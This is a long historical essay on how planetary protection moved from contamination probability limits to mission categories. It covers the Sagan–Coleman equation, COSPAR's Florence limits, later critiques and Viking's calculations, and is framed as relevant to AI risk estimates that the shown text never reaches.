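# From Contamination Probabilities to Mission Categories in Planetary Protection, and What the Change Suggests for AI Risk Estimates

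## The contamination problem and the terms used to describe it

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping spacecraft from carrying living things, or chemicals that could be mistaken for traces of them, between Earth and other bodies in the solar system. Forward contamination occurs when a spacecraft carries Earth organisms or organic material to another body. Back contamination occurs when possibly harmful extraterrestrial material is brought to Earth. The early rules dealt mainly with forward contamination, especially of Mars, which seemed the most likely place within reach to find life.

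In the 1960s the scientists responsible for planetary protection tried to control forward contamination by capping the probability that spacecraft would contaminate Mars. Engineers had to show by calculation that their missions stayed under the cap. Mission categories, each with its own requirements, replaced the cap in 1984.

People now also estimate the probability of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, although none has occurred. The field of planetary protection estimated the probability of contamination for about twenty years, then largely gave up the practice. Whether its experience is relevant to the AI estimates depends on why it did so and how similar the two problems are.

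### Why one microbe could matter

Concern about contamination is about as old as spaceflight. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Four months later the U.S. National Academy of Sciences (1958) passed a resolution urging that the first missions to the Moon and planets not "make impossible forever after" critical experiments. Engineers could already crash a rocket on the Moon but could not yet bring a sample home, so, as Lederberg and Cowie pointed out in *Moondust* (1958), people could spoil certain investigations well before they could carry them out. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who won a Nobel Prize later that year, became the most persistent advocate of caution.

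The particular fear for Mars was that a microbe landing somewhere habitable would multiply, unlike a chemical spill, which thins out as it spreads. In May 1964 a study group met in Florence under COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, and worked through an example that appears in COSPAR's *Contamination of the Moon and Planets*. A single organism that divides once every 30 days, which is very slow for a bacterium, would double about 97 times in eight years, producing 2⁹⁷, or roughly 10²⁹, organisms. The group estimated that the whole Earth had about that many bacteria.

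The example assumes that no microbe dies, that no native organism interferes, and that food and water last for all 97 doublings, which is unlikely on Mars. The group offered it as an illustration, and it should not be read as a forecast. But it does show that the size of the initial dose hardly matters when the contaminant can reproduce. If growth is possible at all, cutting the dose from a thousand microbes to one delays the colony by only ten doublings, or about ten months. This is why the early standards were stated in terms of the chance of even a single living organism.

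Contaminants could interfere with the study of Mars without spreading across the planet. The COSPAR group reasoned that a search for extraterrestrial life is in practice a search for material that behaves like life on Earth, so any instrument able to detect Martian microbes would also respond to terrestrial ones. After a contaminated landing, nobody could tell whether a positive reading came from Martian life or from microbes carried on the spacecraft. Better chemical analysis would not necessarily settle the matter. Lederberg and Cowie asked whether finding DNA in Martian organisms would mean that DNA had evolved twice or that life on the two planets shared an ancestor. Contamination adds a third possible explanation, that a spacecraft brought the DNA from Earth. Contamination could also harm research on a lifeless Mars, whose undisturbed chemistry might show what a planet looks like before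 life begins.

Contamination could not be undone, because no one can disinfect a planet. COSPAR's resolution of 20 May 1964, which the United Nations reprinted in its records, warned that contamination would make the search for life much harder and might permanently rule out a definite answer. Physicists lose little by letting biologists go first, but biologists may lose everything if physicists go first with an unsterilized probe. COSPAR's advisers on harmful experiments proposed that the United Nations declare Mars a "Temporary Biological Preserve", where biological research would take priority over everything else, but the resolution does not include this request.

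The word "temporary" in that proposal reflects the view of most of these scientists, who wanted to protect Mars until the search for life was finished. That interval came to be called the period of biological exploration. In *When Biospheres Collide*, a history written for NASA, Meltzer (2011) quotes Perry Stabekis, a long-serving planetary protection contractor, as saying that the policy protects planets for the sake of science and has no ethical component. Meltzer is not entirely persuaded, and remarks that insisting on good science is itself an ethical position.

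### No accidents to count

An aviation regulator can estimate the probability of a crash by dividing past crashes by past flights. In the mid-1960s there was no comparable record for the contamination of Mars, because nobody had landed anything there. The nearest precedents were on Earth. In a newspaper column, *Are There Bugs on Mars?*, Lederberg listed some of them, including the rabbit in Australia and smallpox in the Americas. These cases show that introduced organisms can do enormous harm, but they don't provide a rate for Mars, because each organism arrived somewhere already full of life it could eat or infect.

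In *Contamination of Mars*, Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg (1967) answered critics who thought the danger negligible and wanted COSPAR to abandon its standards. (Carl Sagan was then a young astronomer at Harvard, and Elliott Levinthal ran an instrument laboratory at Stanford.) The three acknowledged that they were "very ignorant of the relevant parameters", having neither much experience with the spacecraft nor any measurements made on Mars. Both sides relied on laboratory simulations, telescope observations and a few photographs taken by one passing spacecraft.

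COSPAR's scientists chose a probability limit despite having so little data because, Meltzer reports, they knew that complete sterility was certainly too expensive and probably technically unachievable. Heat that kills every microbe can also ruin the electronics. The scientists therefore looked for a probability low enough to protect later experiments but high enough to keep the spacecraft affordable. The Florence group called the desirability of sterility control "absolute" but, in the same sentence, made the required degree of sterilization depend on what risks people judged acceptable. The limit therefore included a value judgement from the start, as well as guesses about microbes.

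### The institutions and four dates

Three bodies, all founded in 1958, shaped the rules. The Space Science Board, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, advised the government on space research, including contamination. It became the Space Studies Board in 1989. NASA, the American space agency, has to turn such advice into requirements for spacecraft. COSPAR, set up by the International Council of Scientific Unions, brings together national scientific institutions and international scientific unions. It cannot compel anyone to follow its policy. According to *COSPAR Policy Development Process* (Stabekis, 2017), it maintains the policy as an international standard for spacefaring nations and as a guide to complying with the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which obliges states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. Advice has often passed from the Board to NASA and then to COSPAR.

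Four dates are enough to follow the story:

- In 1964 COSPAR accepted interim limits on the chance that a lander carries a living microbe and on the chance that an unsterilized flyby or orbiter hits the planet by accident.
- In 1969 it adopted an overall ceiling: a probability of no more than one in a thousand that a planet would be contaminated during the period of biological exploration. It took that period to be the 20 years ending in 1988 and assumed 100 missions to or near the planets.
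- In 1978, after the two Viking landers had examined Mars, a committee of the Space Science Board assigned new and extremely low probabilities that Earth microbes would grow there.
- In 1984 COSPAR replaced the ceiling with categories set by target body and mission type.

Sources differ on the second date. Meltzer traces the one-in-a-thousand figure to a COSPAR subcommittee in May 1966, and the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) puts the start of the policy in 1967. The decision that Stabekis reproduces appeared in COSPAR's bulletin for July 1969. These look like stages in the adoption of one rule.

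### The arithmetic of small risks

Probabilities this small are clumsy to write out, so the literature uses powers of ten. One in a thousand is 10⁻³, one in a million is 10⁻⁶, and three in a hundred thousand is 3 × 10⁻⁵. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, so 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The symbol Pc stands for the probability that a mission, or a whole programme, contaminates a target body. Pg stands for the probability that an Earth microbe released on the target body grows there.

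An expected number differs from a probability, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a lander carries 10,000 microbes and each has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the soil and growing. The expected number of microbes that grow is 10,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01, the average over many imaginary repetitions of the mission. If the microbes' fates are independent, the probability that at least one grows is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00995, which is nearly the same. If the lander carries three million microbes instead, the expected number is 3, which cannot be a probability, while the probability that at least one grows is about 0.95.

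The two figures can also differ when the microbes' outcomes are linked. If 1,000 microbes are sealed inside a component that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking open, and all of them would escape and grow if it broke, the expected number that escape and grow is 1, but the probability of contamination is only 0.001. This is plausible, since Sagan and colleagues observed that microbes tend to travel in clumps. The expected number is never smaller than the probability of at least one event, so using it in place of that probability never understates the risk.

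Planetary protection routinely used an expected number in place of a probability. Its standard formula multiplies a count of microbes by a series of probabilities, which strictly gives an expected number. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, a 2006 review, notes that the formula assumes a result much smaller than 1. Documents from the 1960s also used both quantities. Sagan and colleagues reminded their critics that Sagan's equation gave the mean number of microbes released outside the capsule, while COSPAR's limit applied to the probability that a microbe was aboard.

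When the risks are small, the chance that at least one of many missions contaminates Mars is roughly the sum of their individual risks. If each of 100 missions independently has a 10⁻⁵ chance of contaminating Mars, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 0.0009995, and addition gives 0.001. A ceiling of 10⁻³ spread evenly over the 100 missions that COSPAR assumed in 1969 therefore allows each mission a risk of 10⁻⁵. Addition fails as an approximation when the risks are large. For 100 independent missions at 1 per cent each, it gives 100 per cent, while the true figure is about 63 per cent. Addition never understates the total risk, whether or not the missions are independent.

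Multiplying the probabilities of two events gives the probability that both happen only if the events are independent, meaning that one does not change the probability of the other. Otherwise, the second number has to be a conditional probability, which is the probability of the second event given that the first has happened. Suppose a lander has a 1 in 10 chance of crashing, and microbes escape from its interior in half of crashes but only 1 in 1,000 soft landings. The probability of a crash with a release is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The release rate across all landings is about 0.051, and an analyst who multiplied 0.1 by that rate instead would get about 0.005, which is too low by a factor of ten. In a longer chain of events, each probability has to be conditional on all the earlier events.

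This kind of dependence was a practical concern for Mars spacecraft. Sagan and colleagues treated a crash as one of the main ways for buried microbes to escape. They also asked whether organisms that survive heat sterilization are likely to survive Martian cold. The calculation should therefore use the cold tolerance of those survivors, which may be quite different from that of ordinary clean-room microbes.

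An error in any one factor changes the product by the same proportion. The National Academies judged that several factors had a reasonable basis. For example, analysts could use crash data to estimate the chance of impact and engineering models to estimate the chance of release. Pg had little scientific basis, and estimates published between 1964 and 1978 varied by as much as a factor of ten billion. With the other factors held fixed, the calculated Pc would vary by the same factor.

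## How Sagan and Coleman derived a limit for each spacecraft

The earliest numerical limits for Mars applied to single missions. In 1960 R. W. Davies and M. C. Comuntzis proposed keeping the chance of landing one living microbe below one in a million per mission. Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, thought that figure arbitrary. They preferred to set a goal for the whole exploration of Mars and calculate from it how clean each spacecraft had to be.

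Their article came out in the magazine *Astronautics and Aeronautics* in May 1965, and its central formula is the Sagan–Coleman equation. *Biology and the Exploration of Mars* (Pittendrigh, Vishniac and Pearman, 1966) contains a revised version with the full derivation.

Sagan and Coleman distinguished two ways of deciding when contamination would become acceptable. Under a mission-centred strategy, space agencies accept contamination after a fixed number of unmanned missions, however little they have learned. Under an experiment-centred strategy, they protect Mars until a fixed number of biological experiments have succeeded, however many missions that takes. Sagan and Coleman preferred the second strategy and asked for a probability of 0.999 that the experiments would be finished before any spacecraft contaminated Mars. This left a total permitted risk of 0.001, or 10⁻³. They did not derive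 the 0.999, which Sagan and colleagues later described as a measure of their commitment to the goal.

### From a goal for Mars to two limits

The table uses the letters of the 1966 version and the values of the 1965 article.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability of completing the experiments before contamination | 0.999 |
| N | Number of experiments that must succeed | 1,200 |
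| x | Average number of experiments per lander | 20 |
| L | Probability that a lander works once it reaches the surface | 0.9 |
| E | Probability that an experiment on a working lander succeeds | 0.1 |
| M | Probability that one living microbe on the surface multiplies and contaminates a significant area during the programme | 0.01 |
| n | Number of unsterilized flybys and orbiters | 30 |
| σ | Average number of living microbes that each lander releases onto the surface | to be found |
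| I | Probability that a flyby or orbiter hits Mars by accident | to be found |

M is close to Pg, the probability of growth, except that the microbes must also spread. The 1965 article split E into two factors, the chance that an experiment works as designed and the chance that Mars has the conditions the experiment needs, such as the right kind of life.

The first step is to calculate the number of landings needed. A working lander produces 20 × 0.1 = 2 successful experiments on average. One lander in ten fails, so the average over all landers is 1.8, and 1,200 successes require 1,200 / 1.8, or about 670 landings. In symbols, the number of landings is m = N / (xEL).

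Each landing releases σ microbes on average, and each microbe has a probability M of contaminating the planet, so one landing carries a risk of about σM. These risks are small enough to add together, so m landings carry a total risk of about mσM.

Flybys and orbiters are simpler. Sagan and Coleman estimated that an unsterilized spacecraft carried something like ten billion microbes and assumed that it would contaminate Mars if it crashed there. The risk from each is then just I, and the risk from all of them is nI. The two totals together have to fit within the permitted risk:

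σMN / (xEL) + nI ≤ 1 − p

The exact version has the natural logarithm of 1/p on the right-hand side instead of 1 − p. For p = 0.999, these values are 0.0010005 and 0.001, so the difference is negligible.

One equation cannot fix two unknowns. Sagan and Coleman settled the matter by giving half the risk to landers and half to flybys and orbiters, a choice they openly called arbitrary. That produces a separate limit for each:

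σ ≤ (1 − p)xEL / (2MN)

I ≤ (1 − p) / (2n)

With the 1965 inputs, the lander limit is 0.001 × 1.8 / (2 × 0.01 × 1,200), which is 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. This allows an average of about one lander in 13,000 to release a living microbe. The limit on accidental impact is 0.001 / 60, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The 1965 article printed larger values, 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, because of an arithmetic error.

This derivation treats the number of landings as fixed, although nobody could know in advance how many it would take to get 1,200 successes. Sagan and Coleman dealt with that properly for the case of one experiment per lander. Suppose the last success needed comes after j failures, on landing N + j. They multiplied the probability of that outcome by the probability that none of the N + j landings contaminated Mars, then added the results for every possible j:

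p = Σ C(N + j − 1, j) (LE)ᴺ (1 − LE)ʲ (1 − σM)ᴺ⁺ʲ

Here C(N + j − 1, j) counts the orders in which the failures can occur. The sum has a closed form, [LE(1 − σM) / (1 − (1 − LE)(1 − σM))]ᴺ. When σM is small, this is approximately (1 − σM/LE)ᴺ, which gives the simple formula again with x = 1. The shortcut works because the number of landings needed is usually close to its average when N is large. With one experiment per lander and a 9 per cent success rate, 1,200 successes would take about 13,300 landings on average, with a standard deviation of about 370.

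That tight clustering depends on the attempts being independent, but some of the uncertainty in E is shared by all of them. Part of the doubt behind the value of 0.1 concerned landing sites, since life might exist in some places and not others, and landing at different sites could average that out. But Sagan and Coleman were also allowing for biologists' near-total ignorance of Martian biochemistry. If the experiments were looking for the wrong chemistry, they would fail on every lander, and the programme might never reach N.

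The limit on microbes also gets stricter if the experiments are expected to be less successful. If E is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the programme needs twice as many landings, and each lander has to be twice as clean. Because the strategy centred on experiments, the limit for an engineer baking a spacecraft in 1965 depended partly on how well biologists expected their experiments to work.

### The estimates made in Florence

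COSPAR's panel used this method a year before the article appeared. In a February 1964 letter (Karolinska Institutet, 1964), the bacteriologist C.-G. Hedén invited Lederberg to join a working group on sterilization standards and enclosed a paper by Sagan on the levels required. His questions included how much contamination was tolerable from a flyby and from a lander, and whether the harm was all-or-none or depended on how many microbes arrived. Hedén predicted that the group's verdict would decide all later international action in the field.

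The group met in Florence on 14 May, with Hedén as convenor and Sagan as rapporteur. The Soviet microbiologist A. A. Imshenetskii was ill and did not attend. Sagan and colleagues later wrote that each member present gave a best estimate of every parameter in the equation. The group then calculated the resulting values of σ and, after further discussion, arrived at a final figure of about 10⁻⁴.

The panel arrived at two limits:

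- The probability that a single living organism is aboard a vehicle intended to land must be less than 10⁻⁴.
- The probability that an unsterilized flyby or orbiter hits the planet by accident must be less than 3 × 10⁻⁵ during the initial period of exploration by landers, about a decade.

COSPAR's panel wanted the same limits for any planet where life could not be firmly excluded, including, for the time being, Venus. Its report described the inputs as conservative but did not list them, and Sagan and colleagues said only that some of them differed from those Sagan and Coleman had used. So nobody can recalculate the Florence limits from the published record, or see how far the members disagreed before they settled. Their estimates were hardly independent, since Sagan's paper had gone out with the invitations and Sagan attended the meeting. The impact limit did prove workable, however. Levinthal,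 Lederberg and Sagan (1968), in *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*, cited Mariner 4, which flew past Mars in 1965, as evidence that a useful mission could meet it.

The Florence lander limit covers microbes anywhere aboard, even those sealed inside a transistor, while σ counts only those that get out. When the numbers are small, the two are related by

σ = (probability that a living microbe is aboard) × (probability that it gets out)

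If escape is certain, the two limits are equivalent. If only one microbe in a hundred escapes, a lander that just meets the Florence limit has a σ of 10⁻⁶, and engineers have sterilized it a hundred times more thoroughly than a σ of 10⁻⁴ requires. Biologists and engineers soon disagreed about how likely escape was. Sagan and Coleman advised designers to assume that every microbe would escape until someone had measured how spacecraft break up, how fast wind erodes them on Mars and whether microbes can migrate through solids. The Florence limit doesn't include a number for this caution. A reader who took 10⁻⁴ for the chance of releasing a microbe would therefore overstate the risk that COSPAR had accepted, perhaps by a large factor.

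### The critique of December 1965

On 16 December 1965 an analyst from Exotech, a NASA contractor, told the agency's Bioscience Subcommittee in Atlanta that both sets of limits were weak. The written version is *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*. Wright's *Bibliography on Planetary Quarantine* (1967) lists it under S. Schalkowsky, dated 3 January 1966.

Schalkowsky first corrected the arithmetic. With Sagan and Coleman's own inputs, the lander limit came to 0.75 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the impact limit to 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 4 × 10⁻⁵. The calculation above confirms these corrections. Schalkowsky attributed the errors to Sagan and Coleman using base-10 logarithms where the equation called for natural ones, but this explanation does not fit as well. The base-10 logarithm of 1/0.999 is about 0.00043, less than half the natural logarithm, so that mistake would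 have made the limits too strict. The printed limits were too loose by a factor of roughly 2.3, which is the natural logarithm of 10 and the factor for converting base-10 logarithms to natural ones. It looks as though somebody applied the conversion where none was needed.

This small error matters because thirty flybys and orbiters, each with a 4 × 10⁻⁵ chance of hitting Mars, have a combined risk of 1.2 × 10⁻³, which exceeds the total permitted risk even without counting any landers. The 1966 chapter still gave 4 × 10⁻⁵, although its formula yields 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

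The number of missions was a more serious problem. Schalkowsky calculated that 1,200 successful experiments would require about 670 landings. If nine in ten launches reached the surface, that would mean about 740 launches. P. M. Sprey of the aircraft company Grumman had made similar calculations. Schalkowsky called the number clearly unrealistic, particularly for a programme that COSPAR expected to last about a decade. Opportunities to launch to Mars come roughly every 26 months, so at six landers per opportunity the programme would have taken more than 250 years.

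The figures of 740 lander launches and only 30 flybys and orbiters were also inconsistent. Every lander travels to Mars on a carrier spacecraft, called a bus, which can itself hit the planet by accident, so there should be about as many unsterilized vehicles as landers. With 740 unsterilized vehicles instead of 30, the impact limit would have been about 7 × 10⁻⁷, some 25 times stricter.

Schalkowsky then ran the calculation backwards from the Florence limits. With Sagan and Coleman's value of 0.01 for growth and spread, and the risk again split in half, a lander limit of 10⁻⁴ implies about 555 launches, while an impact limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵ implies about 17 flybys and orbiters. The two limits therefore seemed to be based on different programmes. This assumes that the panel also used 0.01, but Schalkowsky knew of no explicit statement of COSPAR's inputs. A panel that had chosen 0.1 would have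 got the same lander limit from about 50 landings, which is a reasonable number. Schalkowsky therefore showed an inconsistency in the 1965 article, but only gave reason to suspect one in the COSPAR standard.

Schalkowsky mainly argued that adopting a number for the chance of a living organism aboard had little practical value unless the people adopting it also settled how engineers would achieve it. In practice, engineers controlled how long they heated the spacecraft. In the volume edited by Pittendrigh and colleagues, NASA's L. B. Hall wrote that heating at 135 °C cuts the number of resistant microbes tenfold every two hours. NASA assumed that a lander carried at most 10⁸ microbes and wanted a 10⁻⁴ chance that one would survive. This required reducing the number by a factor of 10¹², so NASA adopted a 24-hour heating cycle.

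To show how little the starting number mattered, Schalkowsky imagined a 2,000-pound lander made entirely of garden soil. Soil contains about two million heat-resistant spores per gram, so this lander would start with nearly 2 × 10¹² of them. For a programme of 30 landings, the count would have to fall by about fifteen powers of ten. At Hall's rate that would take 30 hours, only six more than NASA's standard cycle. Schalkowsky concluded that carefully counting the microbes on a real spacecraft had doubtful value when the other factors in the product were so uncertain.

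The example is good, but it assumes that microbes keep dying at the same rate until the expected number of survivors is far below one, and Schalkowsky acknowledged that this extrapolation was open to question. The extra six hours might also have made it harder to keep the batteries working.

### How the limit depends on the number of missions

Reports on the Sagan–Coleman calculation usually give 60 landers, not 670. The National Academies, for instance, quote the 1965 article as assuming 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 biological experiments. Sixty landers with 20 experiments each would attempt 1,200 experiments, but N in the equation is the number of experiments that succeed. At the article's own success rates, 60 landings would produce only 108 successful experiments. Sagan and Coleman seem to have used the number of attempts where the equation needs the number of successes.

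They changed this in the 1966 version, where they supposed that two nations would each launch an average of three landers at every opportunity until 1984, the date they adopted for the first human landing on Mars. That made about 60 missions, 54 working landers, 1,080 experiments and 108 successes. This fix departed from the experiment-centred strategy, in which biologists decide how much they need to learn and the number of missions follows. Sagan and Coleman instead started with the launch schedule and asked the reader to suppose that 108 successes would be enough. They remarked that the number was small compared with the range of things biologists might want to study.

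With the permitted risk, the even split and the value for growth and spread all held fixed, the limit for each lander depends only on the number of landings:

| Landings | Limit on σ |
|---|---|
| 670 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 60 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |

The limit for 30 landings is about 22 times looser than the limit for 670, based on the same information about Mars and microbes. At Hall's rate, that difference amounts to only two and a half to three hours of heating in the oven.

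The 1966 chapter gives 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ for the middle case. This is the result for 54 landings, so Sagan and Coleman apparently left out the six landers that would fail, although a failed lander can also release microbes. They recommended a σ between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. In *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars* (1969), Steg and Cornell assumed 30 missions for the United States alone and got 1.86 × 10⁻³, exactly twice the 1966 figure. They reported that the international limit on the probability of a living organism aboard a lander was by then 10⁻³, ten times the limit set in Florence.

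Both 60 and 30 were poor forecasts of what two governments would pay for over the next twenty years. By 1984 only five landers had reached the surface of Mars, the Soviet Mars 2, 3 and 6 and the two American Vikings. If Sagan and Coleman had known this, their method would have allowed each lander a σ of 10⁻², more than a hundred times the corrected 1965 limit.

Other analysts saw the difficulty early. *A Model for Planetary Quarantine Requirements* (Sherry and Trauth, 1966) describes a model for a finite number of missions, which Sherry and Trauth considered more realistic than an open-ended programme. A year later, *A Sequential Decision Model of Planetary Quarantine Primary Objectives* (Trauth, 1967) assumed that probably nobody knew how many missions there would be or how long Mars would need protection.

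Even a better forecast would not have explained why Sagan and Coleman chose 0.999. They fixed the acceptable risk first and did not weigh it against the science that might be lost through sterilization. Steg and Cornell tried to make that comparison. They gave the data from 30 missions a total value of 100 and, in their basic case, gave contaminating Mars a loss of 100. When every mission's data were equally valuable, the expected loss was 19.4 if the chance of a living organism aboard each lander was 10⁻², and 19.0 if it was 10⁻⁴. Almost all of this loss came from ordinary mission failures. If reaching the stricter level delayed the programme by one mission, the expected loss rose to 21.7, so on these assumptions the stricter standard was not worth the delay.

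The result depends heavily on the value assigned to an uncontaminated Mars. When Steg and Cornell assumed that the loss from contamination was ten times as large, the level at which going ahead without delay became the best choice fell by about a factor of ten. Levinthal and colleagues suspected that the value might be larger than anyone had assumed, because people might one day want to alter the Martian atmosphere with plants designed for the purpose, and stray microbes from Earth could outcompete them. They called the total usefulness of Mars the most crucial belief to evaluate, and did not think anyone had yet analysed it carefully.

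## How missions received a share of the risk and showed they met it

Engineers needed a limit before they could design a lander, so NASA could not wait for a reliable forecast of how many spacecraft would go to Mars. NASA and COSPAR instead divided the ceiling of 10⁻³ in stages, and NASA adjusted the shares as missions flew.

COSPAR first divided the risk among countries. Meltzer reports that it gave the United States and the Soviet Union 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ each and left 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for all other countries. Each share, or allocation, had to cover all of a country's missions to a planet during the period of biological exploration, which COSPAR later lengthened from 20 years to 50.

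NASA's Planetary Quarantine Officer then divided the American share among missions. (Planetary quarantine was the older name for planetary protection.) The officer considered the type of mission and how many similar ones NASA expected to fly, and gave landers a larger share than flybys or orbiters. *Recent Findings on Spacecraft Sterilization Requirements* (1969) adds up the risks much as Sagan and Coleman had, with one total for landers and another for all other spacecraft.

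The contractor Exotech recorded the estimated risk that each past mission had contaminated its target, and the shares planned for future missions. The two Viking missions to Mars first received a share of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ each. After several Mariner spacecraft had visited Mars successfully, the officer raised this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the pair, about 45 per cent of the American share. *Post Viking Planetary Protection Requirements Study* (Wolfson, 1977), which draws partly on experience of working on Viking, confirms a limit of 10⁻⁴ for each spacecraft.

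### Dividing the share within a project

A project could divide its allocation among pieces of hardware or phases of the flight. *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model* (Chamberlain, 1967) shows how detailed this division could be. Voyager was a planned Mars mission, a forerunner of Viking and unrelated to the later probes to the outer planets. Chamberlain drew the mission as a tree that branched first into the launch vehicle and two planetary vehicles. Each planetary vehicle branched into parts such as an orbiter, an entry capsule and the debris they might shed. An orbiter, for example, might explode, spin itself apart or hit a meteoroid, and its fragments might fall on Mars before the quarantine ended. Most boxes in the tree had room for the probability allocated to an event and the engineers' estimate of it.

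Viking's engineers grouped the risks into three kinds. Large objects such as the orbiter or the upper rocket stage might hit Mars by accident. Small debris and gas from the spacecraft might carry microbes there. The lander might release microbes that had survived sterilization or got in afterwards.

Wolfson explains that for the large objects, engineers assumed, as Sagan and Coleman had, that an impact was certain to contaminate Mars, so they could ignore Pg, the probability of growth. To keep the chance of an impact low, they aimed the spacecraft to miss Mars at first and corrected its course in steps, so that it would fly past if its engines or radio failed early. Pg mattered a great deal for the lander, which had to reach the surface.

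### The analyses before and after launch

*A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) describes in detail the procedure it proposed to replace. A project began with a quarantine plan, which stated the project's share of the risk and how the project would divide it. A second plan listed every possible source of contamination, the formulas the project would use and the values it would put in them. Landers and sample-return missions also needed plans for counting microbes and reducing their number. By approving these plans, the officer also settled the methods and parameter values, so disputes about them were supposed to happen before anyone knew the final result.

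Before launch, the project calculated its Pc and reported any departures from the plans. It did further analyses soon after launch and at the end of the mission. A spacecraft visiting several planets also needed an analysis after each encounter, because a flyby could change its chance of hitting the next planet.

The later analyses could replace some predictions with observations. For instance, once a rocket stage had missed Mars, engineers no longer had to estimate the chance that it would hit. But nobody could observe whether a microbe had escaped from a lander and grown, so projects showed compliance for that part of the risk by calculation alone.

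### The contamination formula

Barengoltz and colleagues give the formula for a spacecraft that reaches the surface:

Pc = Σ mᵢ(0) · P(vt) · P(uv) · P(a) · P(sa) · P(r) · P(g)

The sum covers the different sources of microbes. The Planetary Quarantine Officer could specify a parameter's value, the project could propose and defend one, or both could use NASA's book of standard parameters. The book drew on NASA-funded research and on advice from the Space Science Board and a separate advisory panel.

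| Factor | Meaning | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| m(0) | Number of living microbes at launch, after decontamination | The project, from samples, records of parts and heating tests |
| P(vt) | Probability of surviving the vacuum and temperatures of space | Standard values, supported by NASA's tests on bacterial spores in a vacuum chamber |
| P(uv) | Probability of surviving ultraviolet light in space | Standard values, with allowance for anything that shields the microbe |
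| P(a) | Probability of arriving at the planet | The project, from orbital mechanics and the reliability of its equipment |
| P(sa) | Probability of surviving entry into the atmosphere | Standard values and calculations of heating |
| P(r) | Probability of release from the spacecraft | The officer and advisory panel, from laboratory tests and judgement |
| P(g), or Pg | Probability of growth on the planet | Expert judgement, mainly from the Space Science Board |

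Several of these factors are close to 1 for microbes inside a lander, because the lander is supposed to arrive, its walls block ultraviolet light, and its heat shield protects the microbes. The calculation is then roughly the number of microbes times the chance of release times the chance of growth.

Even the number of microbes on a spacecraft was partly a guess. Viking's engineers took about 250 samples at each of several stages of assembly, but swabs could not reach microbes sealed inside solid materials. Meltzer reports estimates for a Viking-type capsule ranging from 100,000 microbes to a billion, which made the heating time uncertain by more than 20 hours. Different specialists also estimated different factors in the product. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, Harrison and North (1973) observed that the people who estimated how many microbes a lander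 would release were almost entirely separate from those who estimated Pg.

### What the limit allowed Viking to release

Because NASA used the expected number of microbes that grow as the probability of contamination, the permitted average number of released microbes is the allocation divided by Pg. For Viking, NASA adopted a Pg of 10⁻⁶, a more cautious figure than the 3 × 10⁻⁹ in a 1970 Space Science Board study:

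10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁶ = 100 microbes

The real allowance was somewhat lower because the 10⁻⁴ also had to cover debris and accidental impacts. With the Board's figure, the allowance would have been about 33,000. Heat sterilization helped Viking meet the limit by lowering m(0), the first factor in the formula.

An average of 100 released microbes is more than a million times the corrected Sagan–Coleman limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. A factor of 10,000 comes from lowering the growth estimate from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, though Sagan and Coleman's estimate covered both growth and spread. The remaining factor of about 130 comes from letting each mission take a larger risk, which NASA could do because it now expected far fewer landings than the 670 in the 1965 calculation.

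The Viking project baked its landers both to limit the number of microbes they could release and to protect their experiment to look for life. Early in the project there was talk of cutting Pg to 10⁻⁹, though NASA never did. Wolfson reports that the project's studies found that, with that value, planetary quarantine would no longer require heating the whole lander. The project decided to heat the landers anyway to protect the experiment. The biologists wanted less than a one-in-a-million chance of contaminating it, and they assumed a Pg of 1 inside the instrument.

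### When microbes share the same fate

Harrison and North worked at the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organization in California. They objected to the formula's structure, regardless of the values used. Their main complaint was that the formula treated the microbes' fates as independent, although all of them depend on what Mars is like.

Suppose scientists think there is a 10⁻⁴ chance that Mars is hospitable enough for every Earth microbe to grow, and that otherwise all of them will die. Pg is then 10⁻⁴. If a lander releases 1,000 microbes, the formula gives a probability of contamination of 0.1, but the true figure is still 10⁻⁴. Harrison and North thought that real opinion lay somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Someone who thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that Mars can be contaminated at all should never put the risk above 1 per cent, however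 many microbes land.

This mistake makes the formula too pessimistic, but Harrison and North also described one that could make it too optimistic. A lander that crashes, and so releases more microbes, is also more likely to have missed its site. It might come down near the poles, where scientists thought liquid water was most likely. A crash there would release more microbes and also give each one a better chance of growing.

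Suppose 1 landing in 100 releases 1,000 microbes, each with a 10⁻⁵ chance of growing, and the other 99 release one microbe each, with a 10⁻⁷ chance. Averaged across landings, the release is about 11 microbes and the chance of growth is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying those averages gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The correct expected number of microbes that grow per landing is about 10⁻⁴, which is about 45 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the rare landings that release 1,000 microbes.

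### The Stanford estimate for Viking

The following year, North, Judd and Pezier presented a more detailed model in *Methodology for Assessing the Probability of Contaminating Mars* (1974). They counted only microbes that could live without oxygen and reproduce at or below about 0 °C, since they thought others would add little to the risk. They then modeled how many of these microbes were on the lander, how they got out, whether they reached usable water, and whether they reproduced there.

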